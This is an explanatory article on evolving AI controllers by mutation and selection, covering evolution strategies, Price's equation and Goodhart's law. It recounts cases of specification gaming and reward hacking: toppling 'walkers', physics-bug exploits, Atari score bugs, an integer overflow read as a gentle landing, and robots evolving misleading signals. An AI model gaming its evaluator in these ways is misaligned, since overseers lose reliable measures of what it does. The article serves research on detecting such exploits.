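# Evolving AI behaviour by mutation and selection, and the risks of behaviour nobody specified

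## How mutation and selection produce a controller

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that repeatedly copies candidate solutions with changes and keeps the better-scoring ones. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good result but do not know how to construct one. The candidates may be lens designs or guesses at the rock layers under a field. When the aim is to produce behaviour, the candidates are controllers. A controller is the program, network or circuit that turns an agent's inputs into its actions. The agent may be a wheeled robot, a simulated animal, a video-game player or software that edits other software.

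Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel published work on evolution strategies, one branch of the method, in the 1970s. In the early 1990s, groups at the University of Sussex and at EPFL in Lausanne evolved controllers for robots, and Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures whose bodies and nervous systems changed together.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such work from over fifty researchers. It adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, that evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness (some variants leave more copies than others). This requires no particular molecule, so evolution can happen in a computer. Copying a block of data serves as replication, random changes to the block serve as variation, and a scoring rule can determine which blocks the program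 copies next.

The designer writes the scoring rule but doesn't specify how a controller should earn a high score. This makes the method attractive but also risky, because a controller can score highly through a trick that nobody had in mind, and the program will copy that trick as readily as it would copy a skill.

### One generation, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants a small two-wheeled robot to drive to a lamp. The robot has a light sensor on each side. Its controller sets each wheel's speed by multiplying each sensor reading by a weight and adding the results. Each wheel has its own two weights, so four weights determine the controller's behaviour. The genome is the data that the algorithm copies, mutates and uses to build a controller. Here it is a list of the four weights.

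The engineer starts with a population of, for example, a hundred genomes of random numbers. The algorithm builds a controller from each genome by using the genome's numbers as multipliers. With the genome (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.0), the left wheel turns at 0.1 times the left reading plus 0.9 times the right reading, and the right wheel turns at 0.8 times the left reading.

Then the controller runs. If the lamp is to the robot's right, the sensors might read 0.2 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The controller sets the left wheel's speed to 0.56 and the right wheel's to 0.16, so the robot turns right, towards the lamp. As the robot moves, the readings change and the controller computes new speeds, for a simulated minute. The evaluator is the code, simulator or test suite that runs a candidate in this way and computes its score. Most of the hundred random genomes score badly because their robots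 spin on the spot or drive away.

The fitness function is the rule that scores each candidate, and selection acts on that score. The engineer might base the score on how close the robot got to the lamp at any point in the minute, with smaller distances scoring higher. This reduces a minute of driving, with thousands of wheel commands, to one number.

The simplest selection scheme then sorts the hundred genomes by score and keeps the best twenty. Other schemes draw parents at random, with odds that rise with the score, so a few mediocre genomes also become parents. This can help later, since a poor controller is sometimes one change away from a very good one.

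The algorithm now makes five copies of each of the twenty, with mutations. A mutation is a change to a genome in copying, and for a list of weights it is usually a small random number added to each entry, so that (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.0) might become (0.13, 0.88, 0.79, −0.04). Most such changes do nothing much, or do harm. (In some recent systems the genome is program text and a language model writes the change.)

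Many algorithms also use crossover, which makes a new genome from parts of two parents. Cutting (0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.0) and (0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 0.2) in the middle and joining the front of the first to the back of the second gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2), a robot that controls its left wheel like the first parent and its right wheel like the second. Crossover helps when a stretch of genome does a job by itself, but it mostly does harm when the parts work only in combination.

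The hundred new genomes replace the old ones and the loop repeats, perhaps for thousands of generations. Each surviving genome has a lineage, its chain of ancestors, and a researcher who has kept records can trace it back to the mutation at which a behaviour first appeared.

Gains accumulate only when all of Dennett's conditions are met. Heredity means that offspring resemble their parents because the genome is copied. Without it, each generation would be a hundred new random guesses that gained nothing from earlier winners. Without mutation or crossover, the population would shrink within a few generations to copies of the best genome in the original hundred, and stay there. Without differences in fitness, the genomes would change at random, with no tendency to improve. When all the conditions are met, a change that improves the steering slightly becomes the starting point for the next change,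 and the algorithm produces controllers that no one would find by drawing four numbers at random, let alone four million.

### What can evolve

The lamp robot's network has a fixed structure, and only its weights evolve. This is the most common arrangement, and it limits the behaviours that can evolve. For example, the robot has no memory, so its wheel speeds depend only on its current sensor readings. If the lamp goes out, the robot stops, whatever its weights are.

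Algorithms that also evolve the network's structure can get past that limit, because a mutation may add a neuron that feeds its output back to itself and so retains some information about the recent past. Evolving structure makes crossover harder, since two networks of different shapes have no obvious place to cut. In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen addressed this with a method called NEAT, which gives each new piece of structure a historical mark so that the algorithm can line up matching parts. NEAT also divides the population into species, which protects a new structure while later mutations tune it.

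A genome can also hold rules for growing the network instead of listing each connection. With this indirect encoding, a single mutation can change many connections at once in a regular pattern.

Evolving program code is called genetic programming. Mutations delete, insert or swap pieces of a program. GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, works this way, and Lehman and colleagues describe its fitness function as only the number of test cases a program passes. Code allows a much wider range of behaviour than a robot's four weights, which can only make it steer well or badly. For example, a program that can open a file may also be able to change it.

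### What gradient training knows that evolution does not

Most neural networks today learn by gradient training, which uses calculus to adjust a network's weights in the direction that will improve a score or reduce an error. In a network that labels photographs, for example, the error is a smooth function of the outputs, which are smooth functions of the layer below, and so on down. Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the error back through the layers to calculate how fast the error would change if each weight rose slightly. A single backward pass calculates this rate for every weight, even in a network with a million of them.

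An evolutionary algorithm receives one score per run. The score doesn't show which weight was responsible for it, so the algorithm has to test other genomes to determine that.

Evolution has fewer requirements than backpropagation, which needs an unbroken chain of derivatives from weights to score. For an agent acting in a world, that chain usually breaks somewhere. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of a controller with weights θ as F(θ) = R(a(θ)), where a is the sequence of actions the controller takes and R is the return at the end. If the actions are discrete (jump or stay), tiny changes in θ leave them all the same until one crosses a threshold, and then the score changes abruptly. The trainer also often has no equations for how the world responds to an action. Evolution needs only a score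 for each controller, so the fitness function can be a count of passed tests, or just a win or a loss.

Another difference is that fitness measures a whole lifetime of behaviour. A lamp robot that backs away for fifty seconds and then charges at the lamp scores the same as one that goes there directly, and the first robot's genome passes on both the backing away and the charge. Actions with long-delayed consequences therefore count towards fitness without any special mechanism, but the fitness function gives no information about which parts of the behaviour were needed.

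### Estimating a gradient from scores

Evolution strategies are a family of evolutionary algorithms that sit closer to gradient training than the lamp robot's algorithm does. In the form now used on large networks there is a single parent, the weight vector θ. Each generation the algorithm makes many perturbed copies θ + σε, where ε is a vector of random numbers from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the perturbation. It runs every copy for a full episode. Salimans and colleagues then move the parent by

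θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where n is the number of copies, Fᵢ the score of copy i and α a step size. Each copy contributes its own perturbation in proportion to its score, after which the algorithm discards it. No individual survives; the parent drifts towards the perturbations that did well.

In practice they test perturbations in opposite pairs, which is called mirrored or antithetic sampling. For one pair the estimate of the gradient is

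[F(θ+σε) − F(θ−σε)] · ε / (2σ)

and the algorithm averages it over many pairs. Hirschowitz and Ramos (2025), in *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, give the same normalisation. Their own robot-training code leaves out the 2, which only doubles the step and which the choice of α absorbs.

In an example with a single weight θ, the score is F = −(θ−3)², which is highest at θ = 3. The search starts at θ = 0 with σ = 1, and the random draw is ε = 1. The copy at θ = 1 scores −4 and the copy at θ = −1 scores −16. Multiplying the difference, 12, by ε and dividing by 2 gives an estimated gradient of 6. The true gradient is −2(θ−3), which is also 6 at θ = 0, so two runs of the evaluator have found it without computing a derivative.

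The match is exact partly because of the choice of ε. For this F the formula gives 6ε², so a draw of 0.5 would have given 1.5 and a draw of 2 would have given 24. The estimates average 6 because ε² averages 1 under the standard normal distribution. Mirroring also helps, because with the unmirrored formula, F(θ+σε)ε/σ, the copy at +1 alone gives −4, which has the wrong sign, and the copy at −1 alone gives 16. Their average is again 6, but either one alone would be badly misleading.

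If the score is instead a reward of 1 when θ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the function is flat at θ = 0. Its gradient there is 0, so gradient training would never move θ. The mirrored estimate with σ = ε = 1 compares a reward of 1 at +1 with a reward of 0 at −1. It comes to 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5, which is positive and so moves θ toward the reward.

The estimate can differ from the gradient of the original function because it estimates the gradient of a different one. Salimans and colleagues describe the objective of evolution strategies as a blurred version of the original, the average score of all the perturbed copies around θ. This averaging turns the step in the original function into a slope. At θ = 0 with σ = 1, about 31 per cent of the copies land above 0.5 and receive the reward. Raising θ from there increases that share at a rate of about 0.35 per unit, and the estimates average to this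 rate over many draws.

σ determines how far the blur reaches. With σ = 0.1, a copy must draw an ε above 5 to cross the threshold, and only about one mirrored pair in 1.7 million contains such a copy. In every other pair both copies score 0, so the parent does not change. Evolution can therefore work without a smooth score, but only if some copies score better than others. A larger σ extends the blur's reach but makes the estimate of the local slope less accurate. Hirschowitz and Ramos note that for smooth functions this error shrinks with the square of σ, while the estimates scatter more as σ gets small.

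The method takes more computation when there is more than one weight, because a mirrored pair measures the slope along only one random direction, and a network with a million weights has a million independent directions. *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018) says that the estimate has high variance, needs many samples and scales poorly with the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues accept that the method resembles finite differences, but argue that the computation needed depends on the difficulty of the problem, which need not grow with the network. For example, giving a linear model every input twice doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder.

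They also spread the computation across up to 1,440 workers. The workers share random seeds, so each can reconstruct every other worker's perturbation, and they only need to send each other their scores. Before each update, they replace the scores with ranks to keep one extreme score from dominating the generation.

### Reinforcement learning as the nearer relative

Evolution differs most from gradient training when a network learns from labelled examples, because the trainer supplies the right answer for every input. Reinforcement learning differs from evolution only in degree, because it also rewards outcomes. An agent acts and collects rewards, and the algorithm makes the actions that preceded high reward more probable. Nobody tells the agent which actions to take.

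Policy-gradient methods, a large family within reinforcement learning, cope with unusable derivatives in a similar way. They add randomness to the actions, drawing each one from probabilities that the network computes, and they need derivatives only of those probabilities. Evolution strategies add randomness to the weights, once per episode. Salimans and colleagues describe the two as ways of smoothing the same problem, and note that adding noise to both the actions and the weights would make the methods even more alike.

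The remaining difference between policy gradients and evolution strategies is how finely they assign credit. A policy-gradient estimate has a term for every action, and its variance grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, whereas the variance of the evolution-strategies estimate does not depend on episode length. Reinforcement learners reduce the variance by discounting, which counts only the rewards that follow fairly soon after an action, or by training a second network to predict future reward. Both techniques tie credit more closely to individual actions but can bias it, particularly when an action has effects long afterwards. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend evolution strategies for long episodes in which actions have lasting effects and no good predictor of reward is available.

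Some researchers use the methods in sequence. Hirschowitz and Ramos train robot arms by a policy-gradient method until progress slows, then switch to evolution strategies with small, bounded perturbations. They report success rates 26.5 per cent higher, in relative terms, than with the policy-gradient method alone. The mathematics gives no reason to think that a badly chosen reward is safe with one method and dangerous with the other, though this leaves aside direct measurements of how the two differ on the same networks.

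### Why traits spread that nobody scored

A fitness function mentions one or two quantities, and a controller has indefinitely many traits. What happens to the others follows from an equation by George Price, who came to evolutionary theory after careers in chemistry, journalism and computing. Let z be any trait that one can express as a number, and let w be the number of offspring that a controller leaves. If copying is faithful, so that offspring have the same z as their parents, the average of z changes in one generation by

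Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where the bars denote averages over the parents. The covariance is the average of the products wz minus the product of the two averages, and it is positive when controllers with more of the trait leave more offspring. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, defines w as relative fitness, with an average of 1, and the division by w̄ then drops out.

In a population of four controllers, two exploit a flaw in the evaluator and leave 3 offspring each, while the other two do the task as intended and leave 1 each. Let z be 1 for a controller that exploits the flaw and 0 for one that doesn't, and let w be its number of offspring. The average of z is 0.5 and the average of w is 2. The products wz are 3, 3, 0 and 0, with an average of 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by the average of w gives 0.25, so the exploiting share rises from 0.5 to 0.75.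 This matches a direct count, since 6 of the 8 offspring exploit the flaw.

If the offspring numbers stay as they are, the ratio of exploiting to honest controllers triples every generation. The exploiting controllers' share rises to 90 per cent, then 96 per cent, and is above 99 per cent after five generations, even though the fitness function contains no term for exploiting.

A trait can spread without causing the high score. Suppose the two controllers with 3 offspring also blink an indicator lamp, which does nothing for them, and let z now stand for blinking. The numbers are the same as before, so the share of controllers that blink rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Blinking spreads because it is on the same genomes as something useful, and it will keep spreading until mutation or crossover separates the two. Finding a behaviour in every member of an evolved population therefore does not show that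 the behaviour was useful.

Price also showed that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best fits offspring number against the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.25 and the slope is 2, so the covariance is again 0.5. Once every controller exploits the flaw, the variance is zero and selection can no longer change the trait, however large the advantage was.

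When copying is imperfect, the full equation has a second term for the average difference between parents and offspring, which Gardner calls transmission. Suppose mutation destroys the exploit in a third of the copies. Then 4 of the 8 offspring still have it, and its share stays at 0.5 because selection adds 0.25 and transmission subtracts 0.25. So a high mutation rate can keep a fragile exploit from spreading, and it will do the same to a fragile skill.

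Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself, because it can be filled in only after we know how many offspring each individual left. Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner answers that this is exactly what a newcomer to football needs to hear. The limit still matters to an engineer. The equation explains how an exploit takes over a population once it exists and increases reproduction, but it can't predict whether a mutation will produce one, which depends on the evaluator and the genome.

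### Fitness exploits and Goodhart's law

A fitness exploit is behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. For example, suppose every trial of the lamp robot begins with the lamp straight ahead. The genome (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives both wheels the same speed at all times, so the robot drives straight into the lamp and gets full marks. But it cannot steer, so it would miss a lamp placed to one side.

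Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune had a similar problem in an experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount. They wanted networks that learn, within their own lifetimes, which objects are food and which are poison, so they changed which objects were edible every generation to prevent any genome from encoding the answer in advance. High-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had been presenting food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could score perfectly by refusing the next object after a reward and eating it after a punishment. They discovered this by analysing the networks and fixed it by shuffling the order.

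The case also suggests why exploits turn up so often. Reversing the last reward takes only a few connections, while recognising objects and remembering their effects takes many, correctly arranged. Mutation is likely to produce the smaller solution first, and that solution will have spread through the whole population by the time the larger one might appear. Lehman and colleagues make the general point that a loophole in the measure is often functionally simpler than the outcome the experimenter intended.

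In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Evolving controllers is a simple case of this. Before any selection, a controller's score may be a fair guide to the quality the designer cares about. Selection keeps the top scorers, including any that get their score in some other way. More generations and larger populations give more chances of finding such a controller.

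A stronger search therefore needs a better measure, and repairing the measure whenever an exploit appears can take several rounds. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' own well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The algorithm stacked all the atoms on a single point. The physicists patched the model, but the next results broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

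Exploits are one kind of unspecified behaviour, which is any behaviour that the fitness function neither required nor ruled out. Such behaviour can be harmless, as when a lamp robot approaches in a leftward spiral or blinks on the way. A good solution that no engineer would have thought of is also unspecified, and may delight the designer. Whether a surprise counts as an exploit depends on what the designer wanted, and designers sometimes realise what they wanted only when they see the result. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that beat the best known designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than twenty metres thick, which nobody had thought to forbid.

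### Breeders and ecosystems

In the systems described so far, a person wrote the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where people choose which animals to mate according to the traits they want in the foals. They contrast it with digital evolution that has no explicit fitness function. In those systems, programs copy themselves and compete for processor time or storage space, and the ones that copy themselves faster become more common. Researchers build such systems mostly to study evolution itself.

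*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, applies the distinction to AI. In its "breeder" scenarios, people impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction; in its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from the environment. Price's equation holds in both, but w is determined differently. A breeder who dislikes the result can change the scoring rule and run the experiment again. In an ecosystem there is no rule to change, because offspring number simply reflects which programs persist. The idea of a fitness exploit does not strictly apply there either, because no designer's intention lies behind the score.

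A breeder chooses the selection criterion but still judges candidates by what they do during testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, call this kind of evaluation "phenotypic" and argue that it will tend to miss rare catastrophic failures in complex systems. A controller that fails disastrously in one episode out of ten thousand has a 99 per cent chance of completing a hundred test episodes without such a failure, and if it scores well in those episodes, the breeder will copy it.

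## Simulated creatures and game players that exploited their worlds

Karl Sims published his simulated creatures in 1994. Each had a body of rigid blocks with movable joints, and a small network that used joint angles, touch and light to set the torque at each joint. The genome was a graph of growth instructions, so one description of a leg could produce four legs, each with its own copy of the leg's circuitry. Sims typically bred them in populations of 300, and the best fifth survived each generation.

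Many of the creatures did what Sims wanted. Some paddled with flippers or swam like snakes, and others inched along the ground. But *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also includes outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating".

### Falling instead of walking

To evolve walking, Sims put each creature on simulated ground with gravity and friction and ran it for ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that he measured fitness as the creature's average ground velocity over that time. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like crawling. Instead, tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, and some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

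A uniform body of mass m and height h, standing upright, has potential energy mgh/2, where g is the strength of gravity. The creature had this energy from the start because the simulation placed it upright, and falling turned the energy into motion. If a two-metre pole topples without its foot slipping, its centre of mass moves one metre sideways, an average of 0.1 metres per second over the ten seconds. A four-metre pole averages 0.2. Every mutation that made the body taller therefore raised the score at once, even without a working joint or a useful network.

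The fault was in the fitness function, which counted any movement across the ground as walking. The simulated physics was correct, since a real tower would fall in the same way.

Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. He ran the simulation without muscle forces or friction until the height of the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum, so it could not hold itself up with its muscles or prop itself against the ground. Any fall was over before scoring started, and further movement had to come from the joints. He also gave more weight to the swimmers' speed late in the test, so that one initial push would not be enough.

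### Two definitions of a jump

Other researchers later reproduced and extended Sims's results on ordinary PCs. Taylor and Massey review several of these projects and describe their own in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. Krčah's *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008) adapts NEAT, the method for evolving network structure, to evolve bodies as well.

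Lehman and colleagues report that Peter Krčah also tried to breed creatures that jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, and occasionally a tall tower that scored well without moving.

This measure adds the creature's standing height to its jump. If a 15 cm creature has its centre of gravity halfway up, a 7 cm jump raises that centre to 14.5 cm. A motionless 30 cm tower scores higher because its centre is already at 15 cm.

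Krčah therefore changed the measure to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its lowest block never left the ground. In the next experiments, some creatures were extremely tall and scored almost ten times as well as before. When Krčah watched them move, he saw that each one was a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over.

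The new measure tracked one particular block. Turning a long body upside down lifts its bottom block by about the length of the body, so a 70 cm pole would gain about 70 cm, ten times the height of the earlier jumps.

Either definition works for an animal that keeps its shape and stays upright, since its centre of gravity and its feet rise about equally when it jumps. Both fail for bodies that Krčah had not pictured. Sims scored his jumpers by the height of their lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, it mostly closes both loopholes, because a tower or a toppling pole nearly always has some part near the ground. But Sims's jumpers got into the air by another trick, which no definition of a jump would have prevented.

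### Exploiting errors in the simulator

Some of Sims's creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together. In certain positions, this triggered an error in the collision code that threw the creature into the air. Any measure of height would have counted this as a jump, so the fault was in the simulated physics, not the fitness function.

The designer has to state the goal more precisely to stop exploits of the score, and correct the simulated physics to stop exploits of simulator errors. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the behaviour would also work outside the computer. The falling towers would also fall in a real field, but the colliding corners would not move anything.

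Sims's swimmers exploited an error in how the simulator calculated motion. The simulator advanced in small time steps, and Sims at first used Euler's method, which treats the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step as constant until its end. This is nearly true for slow movement but badly wrong when a part reverses direction quickly, and the errors can add energy that no muscle supplied.

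A weight on a frictionless spring shows how strongly the error depends on speed. Its energy should stay constant, but in its simplest form Euler's method multiplies it at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and Δt is the length of the step. With steps of a hundredth of a second and ω = 1, the energy grows by about 10 per cent over ten seconds. With ω = 10 it grows about 21,000-fold. A limb in water is not a free spring, and the water takes energy out, so these figures don't apply directly to the swimmers. They do show why fast movement was the profitable kind. Creatures evolved that quickly twitched small body parts and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

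Sims's finished system used a more accurate method, which adjusts the step size to the estimated error. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. So by 1994 people could foresee this kind of exploit, though not the particular bugs.

Evolved creatures still exploited later simulators, despite a warning of that kind. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots from small cubes of material, usually on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Two materials swelled and shrank in opposite rhythm, like muscles, and two were passive, one soft and one stiff. Fitness was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved over ten of these cycles.

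To save computation, the simulator estimated how long a time step it could safely use. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps than small bodies. Lehman and colleagues report that creatures evolved with only a few cells, and therefore with long steps. Their bottom cells sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out with an upward force, which gave the creatures energy to vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor.

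A cell moving downwards at one metre per second sinks a millimetre into the ground in a time step of a thousandth of a second, and a centimetre in a step of a hundredth. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns rises with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long yields a hundred times the energy. Losing cells made the simulation less accurate, and the creatures benefited from the error. The team had to increase the damping at ground contact, raise the minimum body size and change how the time step was calculated.

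Robert Feldt encountered a different kind of error in 1997, when he evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs scored higher for putting less stress on the aircraft and its pilot. Some applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the evaluator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

### Nearly a million points at Q*bert

Sims, Krčah and Cheney's team all used simulators built for experiments. The Atari game Q*bert, in which the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies, was a finished commercial product that people had been playing for decades.

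Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks on Q*bert and seven other Atari games at the University of Freiburg. They used an older and simpler evolution strategy than Salimans and colleagues did. In each generation, they made 798 perturbed copies of a parent network, then changed the parent by a weighted average of the perturbations in the 50 copies with the highest game scores. They let an episode run through several lives to allow strategies that spanned more than one.

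In one Q*bert strategy, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent repeated this over and over.

Two accounts differ on why this worked. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life with each jump but earned enough points for killing the enemy to gain an extra one. Lehman and colleagues write that a known bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers, so neither account is second-hand. If the first account is right, the agent exploited the scoring rules of a game that was working as written, rather than a software error.

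The other strategy relied on a bug in Q*bert. After completing the first level, the agent hopped about seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the game kept adding points instead of moving on to the second level. The agent gained nearly a million points before the episode reached its time limit, while the best score reported until then was around 24,000. The game's own counter rolled over many times because it stops at 99,999. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved this way, and the original developers of Q*bert, who had made a different version, had not known about the bug.

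The million-point score was a peak, and most games scored much lower. The researchers tested the trained network on 30 games, starting each with up to 30 random idle moves, and 22 ended with a low score. The average was 263,242, consistent with eight games near a million and 22 at a few thousand. The other two training runs with this setting averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The exploit was therefore rare and unreliable. It also took a long search to find, as no run averaged more than 8,000 after the shorter training time the researchers tested.

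The algorithm weighted copies by rank, as did the version that Salimans and colleagues used. The best of the 50 copies contributes about 8 per cent of the update, whether it wins by ten points or by a million. This slows the spread of an exploit that only one copy has found, but it gives no protection once many copies have found it, because they then fill the top places.

### Why a trick is often easier to reach

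Mutation tends to produce a small solution before a large one, as it did with the food-and-poison networks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one copy in a hundred carries a mutation that makes its body usefully taller. A population of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such creature in the first generation. Now suppose that walking needs five changes, each as rare as that mutation, and that none of them helps without the other four. One copy in ten billion would have all five, and the same population would need about 33 million generations on average to produce it.

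Real walking is more likely to evolve than that, because even a clumsy shuffle covers some ground and selection can improve on it. Sims's creatures evolved to walk this way after he closed the loophole. Before then, shuffling creatures had to compete with towers that already scored well by falling.

Random mutation also tends to reach behaviours that many genomes produce before those that few produce, whether they are good or bad. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved real two-wheeled robots to approach a light and expected them to steer smoothly towards it, but many spun their way there in loops. Lehman and colleagues report that an extremely large part of the space of possible genomes produces spinning, while smooth steering requires a delicate balance of weights and occupies a tiny part. Spinning was a good solution here, and coped better than smooth steering with high motor speeds and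 with differences between robots.

Evolution can also settle on a simple behaviour and miss a better one, even when the simple behaviour exploits no flaw in the game. In the Atari game Seaquest, most of the Freiburg runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right until its oxygen ran out. This scored far more than random play, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues think evolution strategies have difficulty escaping such easy solutions.

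Ease does not explain every exploit, however. To reach the million-point bug in Q*bert, the agent first had to complete a level, which is part of the intended skill, so a stronger player was more likely to find the bug. Making the intended behaviour easier to learn would therefore prevent some exploits but make others easier to reach.

### What thirty-two anecdotes can prove

Much of this history comes from one collection. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, and several accounts come with videos. The collection is good evidence that exploits occur in many kinds of system and that experienced people encounter them.

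We can't use Lehman and colleagues' collection of stories to estimate how often exploits occur. Researchers whose experiments went as planned had no story to send in, and the editors then picked the best 32 of the 90 stories they received. That share measures only the editors' selection. To get a rate, we would need the number of experiments that all these researchers ran, which nobody recorded. Some of the 32 stories also aren't about exploits. The collection includes software repairs that did no more than pass the tests and organisms that behaved differently under test, but also a six-legged robot that had to walk without putting its feet down and legitimately did so on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but the survey of practitioners they suggest would be a better way to find out.

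Published papers don't give a reliable count of exploits either. The count would be too low, because researchers usually report the experiments that worked in the end. Cheney and colleagues describe their robots, materials and fitness function in detail but do not mention the creatures that vibrated across the floor.

Sims found and fixed the exploits in his simulation, and his creatures went on to evolve many ways of moving that did not rely on them. It is less clear whether Krčah fixed his, since Lehman and colleagues record no third definition of a jump. The physicists who patched their carbon model gave up after the second failure.

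The successful repairs were possible only because someone noticed that a high score was false. Krčah had to watch his creatures to notice, since the numbers showed only a tenfold improvement. Feldt became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions to a problem he thought was hard appeared almost at once. He looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm before he suspected the simulator. Both of them knew what a jump or a safe landing should look like, and they lost only time when an experiment failed. Lehman and colleagues advise viewing simulated solutions regularly and looking for exploits in advance, as an adversary would.

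A fault in a simulation can stay hidden behind a good result. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target, and in a new version of the simulator the search took five times as long as before. The slowdown led them to watch the arm, and they found that its main motor was completely disabled. The networks were still reaching the target by whipping the arm's elbow round to turn the whole robot. The collection could include only exploits that somebody noticed, so it would have missed any that gave no such sign and that nobody happened to watch.

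## Robots that evolved to signal and to mislead

The creatures and game players described so far could exploit only a simulator or a game program. When several evolving robots share an arena, each robot's score also depends on what the others do, and a behaviour can spread because of its effect on them. For example, a robot can emit light that leads others to food or away from it.

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues gave robots lamps but no rule for using them, to find out under what conditions communication evolves and how honest it is. The team included roboticists at EPFL in Lausanne and Laurent Keller, a biologist at the University of Lausanne who studies social evolution.

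Communication is called emergent when agents come to use signals whose meaning no designer assigned. In her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) explains why its origin is something of a paradox. A signal brings no benefit until others respond to it, and a response cannot evolve until there is something to respond to. Earlier simulations had shown that communication can evolve anyway. In 1991 Werner and Dyer simulated blind males that could move and sighted females that could not, and the population evolved signals that helped the two sexes meet. Both sexes gained from meeting, however, and it was less clear what would evolve when information helps the receiver but harms the sender.

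### The arena and the lamp

The arena measured three metres by three metres, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both gave off red light that a robot could see from anywhere in the arena. The food had grey paper under it and the poison had black. A robot could tell the two apart only by driving onto the paper, where a sensor on its underside detected the shade.

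Each colony of ten robots went through ten one-minute trials, each divided into 1,200 steps of 50 milliseconds. The robots started from random positions. A robot gained a point for every step at the food and lost one for every step at the poison, and nothing else counted towards fitness. Each robot also had a ring around its body that could light up blue. Other robots could see the light, but turning it on did not itself change the score, and Floreano and colleagues gave it no meaning.

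At most eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away from the food. A robot that was already feeding could therefore lose points if its light attracted others, even though using the lamp did not itself lower its score.

### Thirty weights in 240 bits

The controller was a network with ten inputs and three outputs. One input registered food and another poison. Each jumped to 1 when the robot drove onto the paper, then faded by 5 per cent per step, halving in about 0.7 seconds. These two fading inputs were the robot's only memory. The other eight inputs came from a camera with an all-round view divided into four quarters, each with one input for the red light and one for the blue light. Every input was connected to every output, which makes thirty weights. Two outputs set the speeds of the robot's tracks, and the third switched on the blue lamp whenever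 its value rose above zero.

Ten of the weights therefore determined when a robot lit up, and the other twenty determined how it moved. A large positive weight from the food input to the lamp makes a robot light up while it feeds. A positive weight from blue light on the left to the right-hand track makes it turn left, towards the light. No weight affects both lighting and movement, so a mutation that changes when a robot lights up does not change how it responds to other robots' lamps.

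Eight bits encoded each weight as one of 256 values between −1 and 1, and the genome was the whole string of 240 bits. When the algorithm copied a genome it flipped each bit with a probability of 0.01. That is 2.4 flips per copy on average, and about 9 per cent of copies had none. If the eight bits form an ordinary binary number, flipping the last one moves the weight by less than 0.01, while flipping the first moves it by about 1 and can reverse its sign. (Mitri's thesis describes the same experiments with an eleventh input, fixed at −1, and so with 33 weights and 264 bits.)

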